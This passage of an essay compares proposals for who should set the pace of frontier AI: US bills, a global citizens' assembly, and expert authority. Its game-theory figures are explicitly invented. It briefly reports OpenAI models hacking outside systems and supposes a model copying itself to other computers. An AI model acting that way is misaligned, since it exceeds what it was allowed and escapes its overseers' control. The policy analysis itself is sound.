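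*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create such a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill* (2026) describes an earlier version that aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, but none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws.

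| Proposal | Who would set the limits | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Left open | None described |
| Amodei's essays | Companies and democratic governments, later an agreement between states | More time for debate |
| Trump administration | Companies, under pressure from officials | Elections |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly companies, though a regulator could block dangerous models | Elections, and probably comments on draft rules |
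| MONITOR Act | A regulator that licenses each advanced model | The same |
| SAFE AI Act | A regulator that could also limit the rate of progress | The same |

A supporter of the bills could say that elections are enough, because voters choose Congress, Congress creates a regulator, and the regulator answers to both. Even groups that campaign on the public's behalf mostly want this arrangement. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Common Cause, Consumer Reports and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). They did not ask for a citizens' assembly.

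This is a good defence of the bills against the charge that they are undemocratic, but they may never become law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that they would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. In the meantime, company leaders and officials decide the pace. Altman recently said the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The other 96 per cent of the world's population, who would also suffer in a catastrophe, have no vote in American elections.

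### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore proposed her global citizens' assembly with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to fill this gap. Their argument begins with why companies and governments that say they want to slow down keep going. They see two races, one among companies within the United States and the other between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the domestic one.

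Many people, including Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

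The following table gives invented payoffs for two countries that each choose whether to pace AI development or race. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A is sure B will pace, it should pace too, because it gets 10 rather than 8. If A is sure B will race, it should race, because it gets 4 rather than 0. If A puts the probability that B will pace at *p*, pacing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so pacing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. At 50 per cent, A would race, though both countries would be better off if both paced.

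In a stag hunt, then, players will cooperate without being forced if they are assured that the others will. Landemore and Tang say that this assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. If reliable inspections raised *p* from 50 to 90 per cent, pacing would be worth 9 to A and racing 7.6, so A would pace.

Whether the race really is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose that a lead in AI is worth 12 to a country if nothing goes wrong and −28 if it ends in catastrophe. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent values racing alone at:

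**(0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × −28) = 8**

This gives the table above. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax values racing alone at the full 12, more than the 10 from pacing together, and would race even if inspectors proved the other side was keeping its promise. With these numbers, assurance can help only if both leaders put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent.

Landemore and Tang may well be right about how Amodei sees the race, but judging by his public statements, Trump sees it as a prisoner's dilemma. Someone would have to persuade him that the danger is real, or make racing more damaging to him politically, before any exchange of assurances.

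### Could an assembly provide the assurance?

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit evaluators, who could do part of the verification by reporting whether a company is keeping to its pace. Landemore and Tang object that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, because the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds they use. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

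A hundred people chosen by lottery could help to decide what inspectors should look for, but they would have to rely on the inspectors to find a hidden data centre or tell whether a company had falsified its test results. "Keeping to the pace" might mean a limit on computing power, a waiting period between models or a ban on letting AI systems design their successors without supervision. Each would burden some countries and companies more than others. A definition from a body that neither government controlled might be easier for both to accept than one that Anthropic had written.

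The assembly could also question inspectors from both sides in public and say whether it believed them. This would reassure no one unless Washington and Beijing both trusted the assembly. A lottery makes it harder for a government to pack the membership with supporters. But someone would have to run the lottery in China, and American officials would doubt that the Chinese members could safely criticise their own government. Chinese officials might similarly distrust a body organised by American universities and foundations.

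Arms control suggests a more direct method. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Neither government needed a neutral witness, because each trusted its own inspectors. If the United States and China allowed mutual inspection of data centres, an assembly would add little further assurance. It would add more if the two governments disagreed about what the evidence meant, or if a third country wanted to know whether both were telling the truth.

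Assurance is therefore the less convincing reason for the proposal. Landemore and Tang's better reason is that no institution can say, on behalf of the people exposed to the risk, what pace of frontier AI development is too fast.

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations created the Dialogue in 2025 as a forum for governments and other groups. The campaign's organisers launched a white paper around the Dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month published recommendations for the next meeting. In September they held workshops to design a toolkit that local groups could use to run their own assemblies. Supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

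This is more practical, since a town could hold a meeting without waiting for the United States and China to agree. Local assemblies might also reveal harms that one central body would miss. But results from groups that recruit members differently and discuss different questions would be hard to combine. The Dialogue also has no power to limit what a company or government does. The Citizens' Track could give people a voice in international discussions of AI, but it would not by itself slow the development of frontier AI.

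### Speed, secrecy, authority and rivalry

One objection to any public role is that deliberation takes too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Citizens' assemblies can also take months. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 people for six weekends between January and May 2020 and published its report in September. The French Citizens' Convention for the Climate had 150 members and held seven sessions over nine months. In 2021, the Global Assembly on the climate crisis recruited 100 people, who deliberated online for 68 hours over 11 weeks.

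An eleven-week (77-day) assembly would just fit within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei would have companies wait between models. But organisers need months beforehand to recruit members, find witnesses and, for a global assembly, arrange translation. An assembly convened after a company announced a dangerous model would probably report after the next model was in use.

An assembly would be more useful for recommending general rules in advance, such as how much risk is acceptable and what should trigger a delay. Specialists could then apply those rules to each model within days. The assembly's advice would go out of date, as the companies' own thresholds do, so it would have to meet again regularly. Money should not be an obstacle. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September. A global assembly that cost ten times as much as the French one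 would need well under 1 per cent of that.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. An evaluator's report might explain how a model helped to design a pathogen or which flaw it found in a bank's software, and nobody should show this to a hundred strangers. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. But to decide how much risk to accept, members need to know how much the model helped and don't need the technical details. American criminal courts face a similar problem when a case involves classified documents. A judge can approve an unclassified summary for use at trial if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to mount a defence as the documents themselves would.

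Whoever writes the summary has a good deal of power. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. A company summarising its own evidence would be tempted to leave out such warnings, which are embarrassing but not hazardous to publish. Evaluators from outside the company should therefore write the summary, and someone with full access, such as a judge or a legislative committee, should check it. Even then, members would have to trust that the evidence they could not see supported the summary.

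The objection from authority is that no global public exists to give an assembly the right to bind states. Its members would be unelected, and nobody could vote them out. If it matched the world's population, only about four of its 100 members would be American, and about 17 would be Chinese. Congress would not let such a body tell American companies when to stop, and many American voters would agree.

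Landemore and Tang could fairly respond that the present arrangement has no better authority over most of the people it affects. A farmer in Kenya has no say in what OpenAI releases, yet would suffer from a pandemic that one of those releases helped cause. This is a strong criticism, but it doesn't give an assembly the right to replace the present arrangement. States could grant that right by treaty. Until they do, a global assembly can only advise, and it would have to influence governments through the quality of its reasons and the attention it attracted.

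The most influential objection in Washington to slowing AI development is rivalry with China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose its lead and the world might be no safer. Amodei takes this objection seriously, but argues that a coordinated slowdown would not necessarily end the American lead. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

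China might see this plan as a request to stay behind. In the payoff table both countries gain 10 from pacing together, but a country that expects to be held in second place may gain much less. If pacing together were worth only 7 to China and racing alone 8, China would have a reason to race even if it trusted the Americans completely. A pact would have to offer the weaker side something, such as a share of the benefits or looser export controls once inspections had worked for a time. Amodei notes that the two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would help each side learn whether the other takes the danger seriously, though it does not limit either side's speed.

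An assembly could do little to make a rival comply, but its members might discuss what the leader should give up in a slowdown and what the follower should get in return. Negotiators for either side would find these questions difficult to raise in public.

### Do catastrophic stakes favour experts?

The case for expert control is strongest when a mistake could be irreversible. If a model starts copying itself to other computers, someone has to shut it down within minutes, which leaves no time for public consultation. Nuclear plant operators likewise stop a reactor without consulting the neighbours first. A slow democratic process could also fail to protect democracy if Bengio (2023) is right. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he argued that AI with superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years, that nobody could guarantee control of it, and that people must act now to protect democracy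 and human rights.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the best-known argument on the other side in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They accepted that studying possible global catastrophes is vital but criticised the field that does it. Its most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", combined the study of how humanity might die out with the moral view that the greatest loss in extinction is an enormous technological future with vast numbers of people. They argued that few people hold this view, and that those who do should not decide for everyone which risks to run.

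Values affect even how the danger is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of the field, defined existential risk to include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Under this definition, a world that chose never to develop advanced technology could count as a catastrophe even if its people lived well. People who accept this view have a reason to oppose a permanent halt to AI that people concerned only with their grandchildren's survival lack.

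The right pace can depend on whether future generations count. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying AI by a year would lead to 10 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, and almost everyone would accept it. If it reduced the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million. People who count only those alive today would then reject the delay, while people who also count future generations would accept it. Specialists can try to estimate the reduction in risk, but their training doesn't settle whether to count future generations.

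Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as damage to users' mental health. This is a fair complaint about attention, but the two concerns can support the same measures. For example, an evaluator with access to a company could look for both current harms and extinction risks.

Cremer and Kemp also worried that people might claim exceptional powers to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom, for instance, had discussed whether the world might need to surveil everyone to stop a few people from using a very destructive technology. A government that obtained such powers to prevent extinction could use them against its opponents.

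Their critique has limits. A danger can be real even if the people who study it hold unusual moral views, and the death of 8 billion people would be a catastrophe by almost any standard. Amodei's argument for pacing is about botnets and the loss of control over AI systems, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about trillions of future people. Cremer and Kemp also had little evidence that a broader public would handle extreme risks better than specialists. People who neglect probabilities, as Sunstein described, could misjudge a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster.

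The events of 2026 also weaken the case for fast authority, which assumes that the person who can act quickly is knowledgeable and careful. In the United States, the person with the most power to act quickly was a president who called the risks a hoax. At OpenAI, if the New York Times report is right, executives overruled warnings from people with relevant knowledge. Breyer's answer would be a protected agency of career specialists. The three bills move in that direction, but none had become law by early December.

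A stop is also easier to reverse than a release. Anthropic's suspended models came back into use after several weeks, so if the suspension was a mistake, the harm was some weeks of lost business. Nobody can recall a released pathogen or a model's published weights. Specialists could therefore have the power to stop a model at once, with the order lapsing after perhaps 90 days unless a politically accountable body renewed it. The public would mainly influence the general rules, including how much risk justifies a stop and what a company must show before it can resume. A company could still lose a great deal from a series of unjustified stops, so it would need a right of appeal.

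### Advising, setting the agenda or deciding

A public body could have one of several degrees of power over the pace of AI:

| Role | What it can do | Existing example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Make recommendations | Climate Assembly UK | The reasons that officials have to consider |
| Agenda-setting | Require an answer, or lead to a vote | The citizens' council in German-speaking Belgium | Whether a legislature debates a speed limit at all |
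| Binding | Make a decision that takes effect | Citizens' assemblies in Gdańsk, Poland | Whether a company may proceed |

An advisory assembly is the easiest kind to set up and the only kind that could soon work across borders. It could tell governments what people from many countries think after hearing the evidence. Like earlier advisory forums on AI, it would probably achieve only small changes.

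Agenda-setting bodies have more influence but still leave the final decision to elected politicians. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament has to debate what the assemblies recommend. In Ireland, 99 members of a citizens' assembly spent five weekends on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. The government put the change to a referendum in May 2018, and two-thirds of voters approved it. The referendum gave every voter a say, but it came about 18 months after the assembly began its work on abortion, and several new generations of AI models could appear in that time.

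Few citizens' assemblies have binding power. The mayor of Gdańsk promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80 per cent of the city's assembly supported, on subjects such as flood preparation. He could keep the promise because the city controlled its own drains. No mayor or UN body controls the training of frontier models. A national citizens' assembly would need the legislature to grant it binding power, and legislators would be reluctant to let people they could not remove decide the future of a large industry. A wrong decision would also be difficult to correct unless a court or parliament could suspend it.

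An agenda-setting role for a citizens' assembly seems the best fit for decisions about the pace of AI. Congress could add this role to any of the three bills by requiring the new regulator to put its proposed risk limit to the assembly every year. The regulator would have to accept each recommendation or publicly explain why it had not. Specialists would continue to judge individual models. Congress could also let the assembly propose a limit on the rate of progress and promise to hold a recorded vote on it by a set date.
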